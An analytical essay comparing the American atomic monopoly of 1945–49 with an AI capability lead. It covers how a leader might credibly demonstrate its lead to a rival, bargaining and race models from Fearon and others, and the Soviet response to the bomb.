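# Measuring and credibly demonstrating an AI lead, compared with the demonstrated atomic bomb

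## What Hiroshima proved and what an AI lead leaves unproved

A lead in artificial intelligence is the amount by which one side's best AI capabilities exceed the other's, measured in a stated unit such as months, test scores, or the length of the tasks each side's systems can finish. A government with such a lead may want a rival government to believe in it, because the rival might then agree to a regime, meaning a set of international limits, inspections and shared benefits that binds both sides. The United States had a comparable lead during its atomic monopoly, which began with the first nuclear test on 16 July 1945 and ended with the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. After Hiroshima, every government knew that the American bomb existed. But Washington kept secret how many bombs it had and how fast it could make more, and it did not know how long the monopoly would last. An AI lead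 is much more like those unknowns than like the explosion.

Whether a rival would believe in an AI lead matters for proposals to use a temporary lead to build a security regime before the rival catches up. Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of War, had a similar idea about the atomic bomb before it was tested. In an April 1945 memorandum, later published in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (Stimson, 1947), he told President Truman that no other nation could reach the American position "for some years", that the position would not last indefinitely, and that proper use of the weapon might bring a lasting peace. Some of the vocabulary for discussing an AI lead comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which asked whether the first project to build a machine far more capable than people would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough of an edge to dominate the world completely.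 A leader that strong could act without the rival's consent, so it would hardly need the rival to believe in its lead. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) questioned the habit of picturing very advanced AI as a single rational agent and treated general intelligence as a comprehensive set of AI services. If that is the better picture, a lead would be wide in some kinds of work and narrow in others, and the leader would need to persuade its rival that the lead mattered.

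### What anyone could see

At 8:15 a.m. on 6 August 1945, one bomb exploded over Hiroshima. The surprise was almost complete because the all-clear from an earlier alert had sounded 45 minutes before and people there paid little attention to small groups of planes, according to the American bombing survey in Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki*. Sixteen hours later, Truman announced that it was an atomic bomb. His statement, reproduced by the National Constitution Center, put the bomb's power at more than 20,000 tons of TNT and its blast at over two thousand times that of the largest bomb previously used in war. On 9 August, a second atomic bomb exploded over Nagasaki.

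After Hiroshima, any government could conclude that the weapon worked, that one bomb could wreck a city, and that a bomber could carry it to a target and set it off at a useful height. Delivering the bomb this way was a separate achievement from exploding it on a tower in the desert. The bombing of Nagasaki showed that the Americans had built more than one, so a sceptic could no longer suppose that they had spent three years' output on a single device and had to guess how many they had.

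The small force used at Hiroshima was new, more than the scale of the destruction. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Stimson on the Bomb* reprints a passage in which Stimson compared Hiroshima with the fire raid on Tokyo in March 1945. The Tokyo raid did more damage and caused more casualties, but it took hundreds of bombers and hundreds of tons of incendiaries, while Hiroshima took one plane and one bomb. That ratio of damage to force made the attack a credible signal, an act that a strong side can perform much more easily than a weak side pretending to be strong. A country without an atomic bomb could burn down a city if it had a large enough air force, but not with one aircraft.

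### What stayed hidden

Truman also said in his statement that the bombs were "now in production" and that more powerful forms were in development. Nobody could check this by looking at the ruins. It was private information, meaning what one side knows about its own strength and the other cannot observe, and the reality was much less impressive than his statement suggested.

The two bombs dropped on Japan were the only two ready. *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)* (Wellerstein, 2018) records that on 10 August General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told the Army's Chief of Staff, George Marshall, that a third might be ready by 17 or 18 August. So for about a week after Nagasaki, the United States had no third bomb to drop. Stimson wrote that, as far as the Japanese could tell, the American ability to repeat the attack "was unlimited", and he quoted the physicist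 Karl Compton's view that surrender came from the experience of the bomb "plus the dread of many more". Stimson was defending his own decision against critics, so his larger claim, that the bomb was the controlling factor in the surrender, needs some caution. That caution doesn't apply to his smaller claim, because outsiders had no way to count the American bombs.

The Americans did not know how many bombs they would need, either. *The Third Shot and Beyond* (2012), by the historian Alex Wellerstein, discusses a telephone call on 13 August in which a general involved in planning the Pacific war and one of Groves's assistants talked about the next bomb and what to do with it. The idea that two had been "enough" took hold only after Japan surrendered.

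Even the secret forecasts of bomb production were too high. Groves's *Bomb Production Schedule* (1945), a memorandum of 30 July, told the Chief of Staff to expect three or four bombs in September, three or four in October, at least five in November and seven in December, or at least eighteen in four months. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) lists actual totals of 2 weapons in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, the year the monopoly ended. The war Groves was planning for ended two weeks after his memorandum, which explains some of the shortfall, but the factories were also in poor shape.

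In April 1947, twenty months after Hiroshima, the United States was the world's only nuclear power and had no nuclear weapon ready to use. President Truman learned this on 3 April, according to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission had taken over the bomb programme from the Army at the start of the year, and its members brought a short written report to the White House. In it they called the supply of bombs "very small" and left a blank for the number. When Truman reached the blank, the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, spoke the number aloud, and Truman looked shocked. The members also reported that none of the bombs was assembled, the civilian teams that used to assemble them had broken up, and the military crews had not finished their training. The reactors that made plutonium were in a precarious state, and certain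 critical parts were in dangerously short supply.

Almost nobody else learned how many bombs the United States had. In January 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, the principal author of the law that created the Atomic Energy Commission and the new chairman of the congressional committee that oversaw it, told an audience in Detroit that he did not know the number of bombs or how quickly the country was making them. *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (Aftergood, 2010) quotes him asking whether it was "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs". Such secrecy suits a leading country as long as outsiders overestimate its stockpile, but a country with five hundred bombs could not have proved it without revealing its records.

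Even officials with access to secret information could only estimate how long the monopoly would last. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects the American predictions, which ran from two years to twenty years to never. Groves said about ten years in September 1945, five to twenty in October, and in November fifteen to twenty if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy. In 1946, the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz said five years. In September 1949, three days before Truman announced the Soviet test, CIA analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, according to the National Security Archive.

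The people with the most access to secret information tended to make the worst guesses. Unlike most other forecasters, Groves knew that the United States and its partners had cornered 97 percent of the world's known uranium, and he knew how hard it was to build the factories. But he did not account for how far Stalin would go in driving a ruined economy towards one goal. Gordin cautions against giving the more accurate physicists too much credit, because the obstacles Groves named were the ones that slowed the Soviets most. Still, a leader can know everything about its own programme and misjudge its lead badly, because the lead also depends on its rival's progress.

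Outsiders also could not tell whether the United States would use the bomb again. Under the strike order of 25 July, crews were to drop further bombs on the listed targets as the bombs became ready. On 10 August Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing, and according to his Secretary of Commerce, Henry Wallace, he said that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. Marshall wrote on Groves's memorandum that nobody was to release the third bomb over Japan without the President's express authority. This change of policy was private, and even if Truman had announced it, a rival could not have been sure that he or the next president would keep to it. This is a commitment problem, meaning that a side cannot bind itself not to exploit its greater strength later. Proving that a weapon works does not solve this problem and may well make it worse.

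### The 1945 argument over a harmless demonstration

Some of the scientists who worked on the bomb saw that how it was demonstrated would matter. In June 1945, before the first test, a committee at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory sent the government *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). It proposed setting off the bomb "on the desert or a barren island" in front of representatives of all the United Nations. America could then tell the world, "You see what weapon we had but did not use." If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States might use the bomb against it with the approval of the United Nations and of the American public, perhaps after an ultimatum.

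The committee reasoned that every great power had cause to fear nuclear war, so only mutual distrust stood in the way of an agreement to prevent it. A country that had built such a weapon in secret and then used it without warning would struggle to convince anybody that it wanted the weapon abolished. Restraint might have convinced them, because American soldiers were dying in the war that the bomb might shorten. Economists and political scientists would now call this a costly signal, which is credible because a bluffer would not be willing to send it. The restraint would have signaled intention, while the explosion itself would have demonstrated capability.

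The second half of the Franck Report, which is quoted less often, gives a reason not to demonstrate the bomb. If international control has little chance, it argues, even a harmless demonstration may be a mistake, because the arms race will begin in earnest "not later than the morning after". The report estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw level. (The Soviet test came four years and three weeks after Hiroshima, so the lower figure was better than nearly anything the intelligence services produced.) Meanwhile, American production was about to enter a new stage that could yield a substantial stockpile in five or six years. On this view, it was better for other nations to join the race reluctantly and "on the basis of guesswork", without definite knowledge that the "thing does work". The committee also saw drawbacks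 to secrecy: leaks might start the race anyway, the public might not pay for a programme it had never seen, and secret development, once confirmed, would itself breed distrust.

The government's scientific advisers rejected the demonstration within a week. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, which Robert Oppenheimer signed, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote that they could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. The Interim Committee, which Stimson chaired, advised the President on the bomb and had already recommended on 1 June using it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. On 21 June the committee sided with the scientists, according to an official history from the Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information.

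The case against a demonstration was partly practical. Stimson thought that nothing would have hurt the effort to obtain surrender more than "a warning or a demonstration followed by a dud", and he called a dud "a real possibility". The New Mexico test would use a stationary device, so it could not conclusively prove that any given bomb would explode when dropped from an aircraft, at a set height, by a complicated mechanism that nobody could test on the ground. Stimson also wrote that there were "no bombs to waste". A demonstration would have used one of the two bombs ready in early August, and a third was more than a week away.

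The two groups were largely answering different questions. The panel asked what would make Japan surrender in the summer of 1945, while Franck's committee asked what would make the Soviet Union and everyone else accept controls afterwards. A desert explosion could easily have been too weak to make Japan surrender but about right for winning support for controls. The panel did consider other countries' reactions. Compton and his colleagues wanted Washington to tell Russia, France and China about its progress before using the bomb, and to ask for suggestions on how to cooperate. According to OSTI, the Interim Committee reduced this to a recommendation that Truman tell the Soviets at the Potsdam conference in July that the United States had a new kind of weapon and meant to use it on Japan.

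### An AI lead beside the bomb

In August 1945 one side had an atomic bomb and the others did not, whereas the two leading AI powers both have AI and disagree about how much better one side's is. The size of the lead depends heavily on the unit. One common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If the leader's best model has a time horizon of sixteen hours and the rival's has one of eight, the lead is a factor of two. If time horizons double every four months, the same lead is four months, which sounds much less alarming. The American monopoly was also partly a matter of degree. Gordin attributes some of the bad forecasts of when it would end to people who all said "five years" but meant different things by "having the bomb": a working reactor, a first test or a sizable stockpile. But there was also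 a yes-or-no question of whether a country had a bomb that worked, and Hiroshima settled it for the United States. An AI lead may involve no such question, or dozens of small ones.

The bomb also had a decisive test. Stimson wrote that nobody could be certain of success until a bomb had exploded. One did in New Mexico, and Groves reported that it had released the energy of 21,000 to 24,000 tons of TNT. No single test can settle what an AI model can do in the same way. Some of its abilities may be latent, meaning that no test or use has yet revealed them. Finding them takes elicitation, which is the use of prompting, tools and extra training to discover the most a model can do. A good score shows that the model can do at least that much, but a poor score may mean only that the testers didn't try hard enough. The nearest atomic equivalent is perhaps the stockpile of April 1947, a set of parts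 that needed a skilled crew to turn it into weapons. The commission knew what those parts would make, whereas the owner of a new model may not know what it can do. The leader can therefore misjudge its own model as well as its rival's, and the rival can reasonably doubt the leader's account of the gap.

Nobody could have faked the destruction of Hiroshima, but an AI demonstration can be partly faked because a rival government sees the output and very little of how it was produced. The rival can't easily tell how many attempts failed, how much computing power was used, or how much people helped. A weaker side could exaggerate its ability by picking its best result out of a thousand or by having experts quietly improve it. Results that are hard to find and easy to check are more convincing. For example, a proof of a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades is right or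 wrong whoever wrote it. But such results show strength in one field, and the rival may care about a different one.

A demonstration of an AI lead goes out of date faster than the one at Hiroshima did. Nobody in 1948 wondered whether atomic bombs still worked. When Washington put its plan for international control, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in June 1946, ten months after the attacks, it had more than three years of monopoly left. An AI lead of six months means, roughly, that the rival will be able to do in six months what the leader can do today. By then the leader will probably have moved on, so the lead may persist, but the old demonstration no longer shows it. A leader who wants a rival to keep believing in the lead through a year or two of negotiation has to keep demonstrating it, and each demonstration has drawbacks.

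Demonstrating the bomb gave away fairly little. Hiroshima showed that a bomb could be built, which the pessimistic half of the Franck Report treated as a real loss, but it did not reveal the designs or the factories. (Soviet spies learned a good deal about the American programme, but not from watching the explosions.) How much an AI demonstration gives away varies greatly with the capability. If a model is shown to prove a theorem, the rival learns that such a model is possible, and perhaps which line of research to fund. If the rival can question the model at length, it may get answers it can use to train its own. The worst case is a clandestine capability, one that loses value once the rival learns enough to counter or copy it. If a model has found a way into the rival's military networks, a live demonstration would be extremely convincing, but the rival's engineers would immediately start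 fixing the vulnerability.

Cryptography offers partial ways around this. With a hash commitment, the leader publishes a short fingerprint of a secret file and can later prove that the file existed, unchanged, on that date. With a zero-knowledge proof, the leader can show that a statement such as "We have a file that solves this equation" is true without revealing anything else. Both tools need something exact to work on, so "We are eight months ahead" would first have to be turned into a precise claim about particular models and tests.

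## When a rival's belief in the lead makes it accept limits

Proving a lead is worth the trouble only if believing in it would make a rival more willing to accept limits. It often would, but belief can also make no difference or make agreement harder. The usual tools for telling these cases apart come from the study of war.

### The bargain both sides should prefer

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why two sides go to war instead of settling. Wars are costly, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war would produce.

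In Fearon's simplest model, two states disagree over something they can divide, worth 1 in total. If they fight, the leader wins all of it with probability p, and fighting costs each side c. (Fearon lets the two costs differ.) The leader can therefore expect p − c from fighting and the rival (1 − p) − c, so the rival should accept any share at least that large. Together they expect only 1 − 2c from fighting, so a peaceful deal leaves 2c more to divide, and some divisions make both better off than fighting would. Fearon calls these divisions the bargaining range. In his example, two people can either split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31.

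Fearon's contest is a war, but with AI it could also be an unrestrained race in which both sides spend heavily and cut corners on safety, and the winner dictates terms. The rival's share is whatever the regime gives it, such as access to the leader's models, part of the economic gains, or a vote on the rules. The higher the rival thinks p is, the smaller the share it will accept, which is the basic reason for a leader to want its rival to believe in the lead.

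The model assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the thing in dispute can be divided. Fearon thinks truly indivisible disputes are rare, because states can add side payments or take turns, and he notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. But Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, doubt that a technology race is like dividing up a prize, because the prize may be so large, and may arrive so suddenly, that the winner gets nearly everything.

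Their objection is serious, but it narrows the bargaining range more than it removes it. Fearon measures costs relative to the stakes. If winning means ruling the world, the money spent on a race is trivial by comparison and c might be 0.01, which leaves only 2% of the prize to bargain over. But a race that might end in disaster for the winner too has a high c, however large the prize is.

### A worked example

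Suppose the rival doesn't know whether it faces a strong leader, who would win a contest 85% of the time, or a weak one, who would win 55% of the time. A contest reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The leader proposes a regime that gives the rival a payoff of 0.2.

| | Strong leader | Weak leader |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's chance of winning a contest | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Value of a contest to the leader | 0.75 | 0.45 |
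| Value of a contest to the rival | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Leader's share if the rival accepts | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If the rival thinks the leader is strong with probability q, it expects 0.35 − 0.3q from a contest. When q is at least 0.5, that is no more than the 0.2 it is offered, so the rival accepts if it thinks the leader is at least as likely to be strong as weak.

Suppose the rival's belief in the lead starts at 30%. It then expects 0.26 from a contest, which is more than the 0.2 it would get under the regime, so it turns the regime down. If the leader is in fact strong, both sides end up worse off. The rival gets 0.05 instead of 0.2, and the leader gets 0.75 instead of 0.8.

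Suppose the leader stages a demonstration that strong leaders succeed at 90% of the time and weak leaders can fake 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 leaders, 270 of the 300 strong ones succeed and 140 of the 700 weak ones fake it. A rival that sees a successful demonstration should therefore put the probability that the leader is strong at 270 out of 410, or 66%, and it accepts the limits. If weak leaders can fake the demonstration 60% of the time, 420 of them do, so the probability falls to 270 out of 690, or 39%, and the rival refuses.

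The demonstration may look the same in both cases, with only the rival's opinion of what a weak leader could have done changing. Making the demonstration more reliable hardly helps. If strong leaders succeeded every time but weak ones still faked it 60% of the time, the rival's belief in the lead would reach only 42%. A leader should therefore focus on making the demonstration hard to fake, and in this case it needs to get the faking rate below about 39%.

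Even when the signal works, about a third of the leaders who send it are bluffing, and the rival accepts because the deal is worth it on average. When faking is rare, a leader who tries to send the signal and fails is worse off than before, which was Stimson's worry about a dud. Only 30 strong leaders fail, compared with 560 weak ones, so a failure lowers the rival's belief that the leader is strong from 30% to 5%.

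How much the rival would lose from a contest also matters, and the leader may not know this. If the rival would lose only 0.02, perhaps because it cares more about the stakes, it needs to be 77% sure that the leader is strong, and the good version of the signal is no longer enough. Fearon shows that war can break out even between states that agree about who is stronger, because one misjudged how much the other minded fighting and demanded too much.

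### Why a weak leader bluffs

If everybody knows that a leader is weak, it has to offer the rival at least 0.35 and keeps at most 0.65. If it can pass for strong, it keeps 0.8, so a successful bluff gains it 0.15, or 0.35 if the alternative is no deal. A strong leader gains only 0.05 from convincing the rival, going from 0.75 to 0.8, because it would do well in a contest anyway.

So a weak leader has more to gain from an impressive demonstration than a strong one, and a demonstration isn't credible just because it requires a large sacrifice. If it requires a sacrifice of 0.1 from every leader, a weak leader will make it and a strong one won't. To distinguish them in this example, the demonstration must require a sacrifice of less than 0.05 from a strong leader and more than 0.15 from a weak one.

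A larger offer to the rival may not be enough to replace proof of the leader's strength. A rival that sees a 30% chance that the leader is strong should accept 0.26, leaving the leader with 0.74. A strong leader would not offer this, because it can get slightly more, 0.75, from a contest. Only a weak leader would make the offer, and a rival that works this out will refuse. Proof matters less when both sides expect a contest to be more damaging. If the damage were 0.12 for each side, the rival would accept 0.24, and the strong leader would prefer the remaining 0.76 to the 0.73 it could get from a contest. The regime could then go ahead without proof.

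Words alone are even less convincing than an easily faked demonstration. Fearon proves that in his model, if a side loses nothing by making an announcement, the other side behaves the same way whatever it hears. If some announcement got better treatment, everybody would make it, and it would no longer convey information. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but three days earlier the German state secretary had predicted that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The Germans knew that Russia would talk like this whether or not it was prepared to fight.

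Even a strong side with every reason to be honest may be unable to prove its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about 50 percent if it attacked at once. He had better intelligence on Russian forces than the Russians had on his, and he knew what ten years of reform had done for the Japanese army. According to Fearon, most historians think that Japan would have accepted a compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims of strength, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely. Much of what a leader in AI could show a rival's generals may likewise be a clandestine capability, which loses value when revealed.

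If leaders reasoned as the model assumes, a rival's refusal to back down should make them think that it is militarily stronger than they had supposed. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders often revise their view of how willing a rival is to fight. This suggests that governments don't easily change their minds about relative power. It doesn't show that demonstrations fail, because a demonstration is more direct evidence of strength than stubbornness in negotiations. Even if governments did change their minds easily, the theory would predict tendencies more than events. Erik Gartzke's reply to Fearon, *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), argues that uncertainty about a rival's strength or willingness to fight is necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why one particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

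### When proof of a growing lead makes a deal harder

The leader's strength stayed fixed in that example, but AI leads grow and shrink. In Fearon's second explanation for war, the commitment problem, a shift in power can wreck a deal even when both sides agree exactly on who is stronger, so more information does not solve the problem.

He supposes that the dispute comes up again in every period. The leader would win a contest with probability p₁ now and with a higher probability p₂ from the next period on. In each period the leader makes a demand and the rival either gives in or fights, and a fight settles the matter for good. Once the leader has grown stronger, it will demand as much as the rival would give up without fighting, and no authority exists that could hold it to an earlier promise to ask for less. The rival therefore compares fighting now with the best terms the leader can offer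 now, followed by harsh terms for ever. It fights if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where δ is the value it puts on the next period relative to this one.

The same two strengths can also describe one leader at different times, with p rising from 0.55 to 0.85. Each period's stake is worth 1 and δ is 0.9, so the whole future is worth 10. A contest reduces each side's payoff by 1, or a tenth of that total. From the second period on, the leader can demand 0.95 of each stake and leave the rival 0.05. Even if the leader hands over the entire first-period stake, giving in is worth only 1.45 to the rival, while fighting at once is worth 3.5, so the rival fights.

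If the rival had believed that p would stay at 0.55, it would have settled peacefully for 0.35 in every period. The deal failed because the rival knew that the lead would grow. In Fearon's account, the declining side attacks because it fears "the peace it will have to accept", not because it fears a later attack. His main historical case is Germany in 1914, whose leaders were alarmed at the growth of Russian power, although he doesn't think this fear was enough to cause the war by itself.

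With AI, "fighting at once" could mean a crash programme that skips safety work, not only a military attack. A leader gives its rival a reason to act now if it shows that its models are improving faster than the rival's, or that they are speeding up the leader's own research. This may be the most impressive evidence a leader has, but it is also the most likely to frighten the rival out of a deal.

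The terms of a regime can make the problem worse. Fearon describes the Soviet demand in 1939 for some small islands near Leningrad, which Finland refused partly because it thought Stalin would use them to press for more. The islands mattered less than the bargaining power that came with them. A limit on advanced chips or on the size of training runs has a similar effect if it binds the rival more tightly than the leader, because accepting it weakens the rival in the next negotiation. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan although it had no doubt that the American bomb worked, and more proof would hardly have changed its answer.

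Fearon notes that a rising state can give away or limit some of the sources of its new strength, so that its rival has less to fear from waiting. In the older European balance of power, states that gained territory were expected to let others gain too, a practice known as compensation. A leader needs to back its promises of restraint with concessions of this sort, because the promises alone will not bind it once it is strong enough to break them.

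### The argument that it is safer not to know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) concludes that rivals might be better off not knowing each other's progress. It models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Here e is the enmity between teams, and when it equals 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for a team as a disaster.

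They then worked out how much safety each team would choose if it knew no team's capability, only its own, or every team's. The next table gives numerical results from their formulas for two teams.

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster: enmity 1, μ = 2 | Risk of disaster: enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

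Ignorance is safest in both columns, because a team that doesn't know whether it is good or bad at building AI sees little point in taking large risks. Either of the other two rows can be the safer one. When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take large risks, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When everyone's capability is public, it is enough for the top two teams to be close. Secrecy is therefore safer between bitter enemies when capability matters a great deal, but openness can be safer when enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than skill. Armstrong and his co-authors call the general pattern "the curse of too much information".

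These figures average over every gap that chance might produce, but a government deciding whether to reveal its lead already has some idea of the gap. For such a government, the model supports revealing a large lead and hiding a small one. Under the first column's assumptions, a leader with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75 if capabilities are secret, which means a 25% risk of disaster whatever the rival's capability. If capabilities are public and the rival is at 0.3, the rival gives up, the leader can choose complete safety, and the risk falls to zero. If the rival is instead at 1.3, each cuts safety to get ahead of the other, and the risk rises to 80%.

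The teams in this model also don't negotiate. Armstrong and colleagues ask how much safety the teams will give up while racing, and don't consider whether they could agree to stop. They concede in a footnote that secrecy can reduce trust and make agreements harder to reach.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager questioned another assumption, that the team with the higher score always wins. In their model, two states compete, and the better performer is more likely to win but not certain to. The size of its advantage depends on a parameter m, which they call decisiveness. If one side's performance is ahead by 0.2, it wins about 60% of the time when m is 2, 77% when m is 6, and 98% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, their model turns into the earlier one.

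Races generally become more dangerous as their decisiveness, m, rises. When m is low, cutting corners on safety adds little to a state's chance of winning, so neither state does much of it. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, except in highly decisive races between bitter enemies. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge stops being safer when m reaches about 6. Complete ignorance of capabilities is never worse than private knowledge, but they consider it unrealistic because states usually have some idea how to build what they are building.

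Their example of changing decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could tell how much extra effort would help, and American, German and Soviet physicists went on publishing their results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast the remaining work fairly well, and the race became more dangerous. They expect a race to be decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Much of today's competition between AI models fits that description, since more computing power brings fairly predictable gains. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on their finding that openness is usually safer.

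Emery-Xu and his co-authors also offer historical cases, which are less convincing than the mathematics. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the Americans would believe they were far behind and back down. Instead, the United States built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles to its own 40, and by 1965 it had more than a thousand. Emery-Xu and his co-authors think the Americans might not have raced if the Soviets had backed up the boast with evidence. But that same month the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which everyone could verify, and that also set off a race. They explain this by the small size of the gap in space, which the Americans showed by launching their own satellite four months later. But nobody in Washington could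 have been sure in October 1957 that the gap was small. Both cases suggest instead that a rich rival that believes it is behind may try to catch up.

A rival's reaction probably depends on how hostile it is as well as how far behind it is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. In the model, if the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state holds off unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in a 2021 model by Stafford and others, a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. That is a reason for caution about proving a large lead to a bitter enemy.

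### What a pause offers the side that is behind

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled a choice closer to an actual treaty. Two states each decide whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, an AI that greatly outperforms people at virtually all economically relevant work. A winner that raced causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe costs both sides C. Unlike Armstrong and his co-authors, they allow the catastrophe to be much worse than losing.

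These numbers and the gap in capability determine which of four situations the two states end up in. Both pause if both fear catastrophe enough, and both race if neither does. In a middle region, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. In another, the leader pauses and the rival races to overtake it.

According to the paper's formulas, pausing makes sense in more cases when uncertainty is moderate than when it is low. If the two sides are level and the winner takes everything, each will join a mutual pause under low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) if C is at least 1.6. Under moderate uncertainty (σ = 0.2), a C of 0.8 is enough, so the states need to fear the catastrophe only about half as much.

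Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their mathematics it determines how easily luck can overturn a gap. It is the inverse of decisiveness (σ = 1/m), so their result agrees with that of Emery-Xu, Park and Trager that less decisive races are less dangerous. The result doesn't support keeping a rival guessing about the gap, because both states in the model still know exactly who is ahead. Roussel and colleagues only conjecture, based on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, that doubt about the gap itself would help too.

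Their formulas also imply that a larger lead makes the rival less willing to pause. When uncertainty is low and the leader is ahead by 0.2, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both sides pause. It will then join a mutual pause however little it fears catastrophe, but the rival will join only if C is at least 3.6, compared with 1.6 when the two are level.

The bargaining model predicts the opposite because Fearon's rival receives a share of the prize. The pause gives the rival only a slower contest that it will probably still lose, so it may as well gamble, particularly since a failed gamble against a cautious leader causes no catastrophe. If losing is less terrible, with W at 0.7 instead of 1, the rival changes its mind more easily, and the C it requires falls from 3.6 to 2.2. A leader that proves its lead and then asks only for a moratorium may therefore be making its own task harder,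 so it needs to offer the rival something at the same time.

The leader's offer also has to overcome the commitment problem. A leader could pay the rival to stay out of the race, but once it was far enough ahead it would have no reason to keep paying, and the rival can foresee this. *The IAEA Solution*, a model by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, examines a different trade, in which the rival gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power under a treaty in which most of them promise not to build nuclear weapons. The shared knowledge keeps the rival capable of resuming the race if the leader cheats, and the threat that it will do so deters cheating, so the pact can enforce itself.

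In that model, when the rewards for finishing first are high, the two sides can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A rival that is nearly level has too good a chance of winning to give up. A rival that is hopelessly far behind would welcome a deal, but the leader does not need one. This limits how large a lead it is useful to prove, because a leader that shows its rival can no longer affect the outcome also shows that nothing would make the leader keep its promises.

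In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) thinks that what each government wants from an agreement may depend sensitively on the size of the gap between the two leading states. His example assumes that American AI models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. All the formal models in this section measure the gap in abstract units or as a chance of winning, and there is no accepted way to convert seven months into either. In the worked example, the bargain depended entirely on whether the leader's chance of winning was 0.55 or 0.85, and two governments could agree on the seven months but disagree about that chance.

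## How the Soviet Union responded to the American atomic monopoly

The years from 1945 to 1949 are the closest thing to a historical test of whether an unmistakable lead persuades a rival to accept the leader's terms. Stalin had no doubt that the American bomb worked, and in June 1946 the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb in 1949.

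### The hint at Potsdam

Truman first mentioned the bomb to Stalin at the Potsdam Conference on 24 July 1945, eight days after the New Mexico test. After the afternoon session, Truman walked round the table and told him that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. According to the recollections in the Office of the Historian's *Editor's Note*, Stalin answered that he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan. He asked no questions. On the back of a photograph now in the Truman Library, Truman wrote that Stalin had smiled and thanked him, "but he did not know what I was talking about".

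Soviet intelligence knew a good deal about the bomb. Two weeks earlier Vsevolod Merkulov, the head of state security, had addressed a report to Lavrenty Beria, the Stalin lieutenant who oversaw Soviet intelligence. Merkulov wrote that the Americans would test an atomic bomb that month (National Security Archive, *Letter from the USSR People's Commissar for State Security*, 1945). He described a five-kilogram ball of plutonium inside layers of aluminium and explosive, and put its power at 5,000 tons of TNT, about a quarter of the true figure. He also reported that the United States had 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in April and was making about 7.5 more each month. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, had 6.5 kilograms of plutonium, which by his figures was slightly more than one bomb needed.

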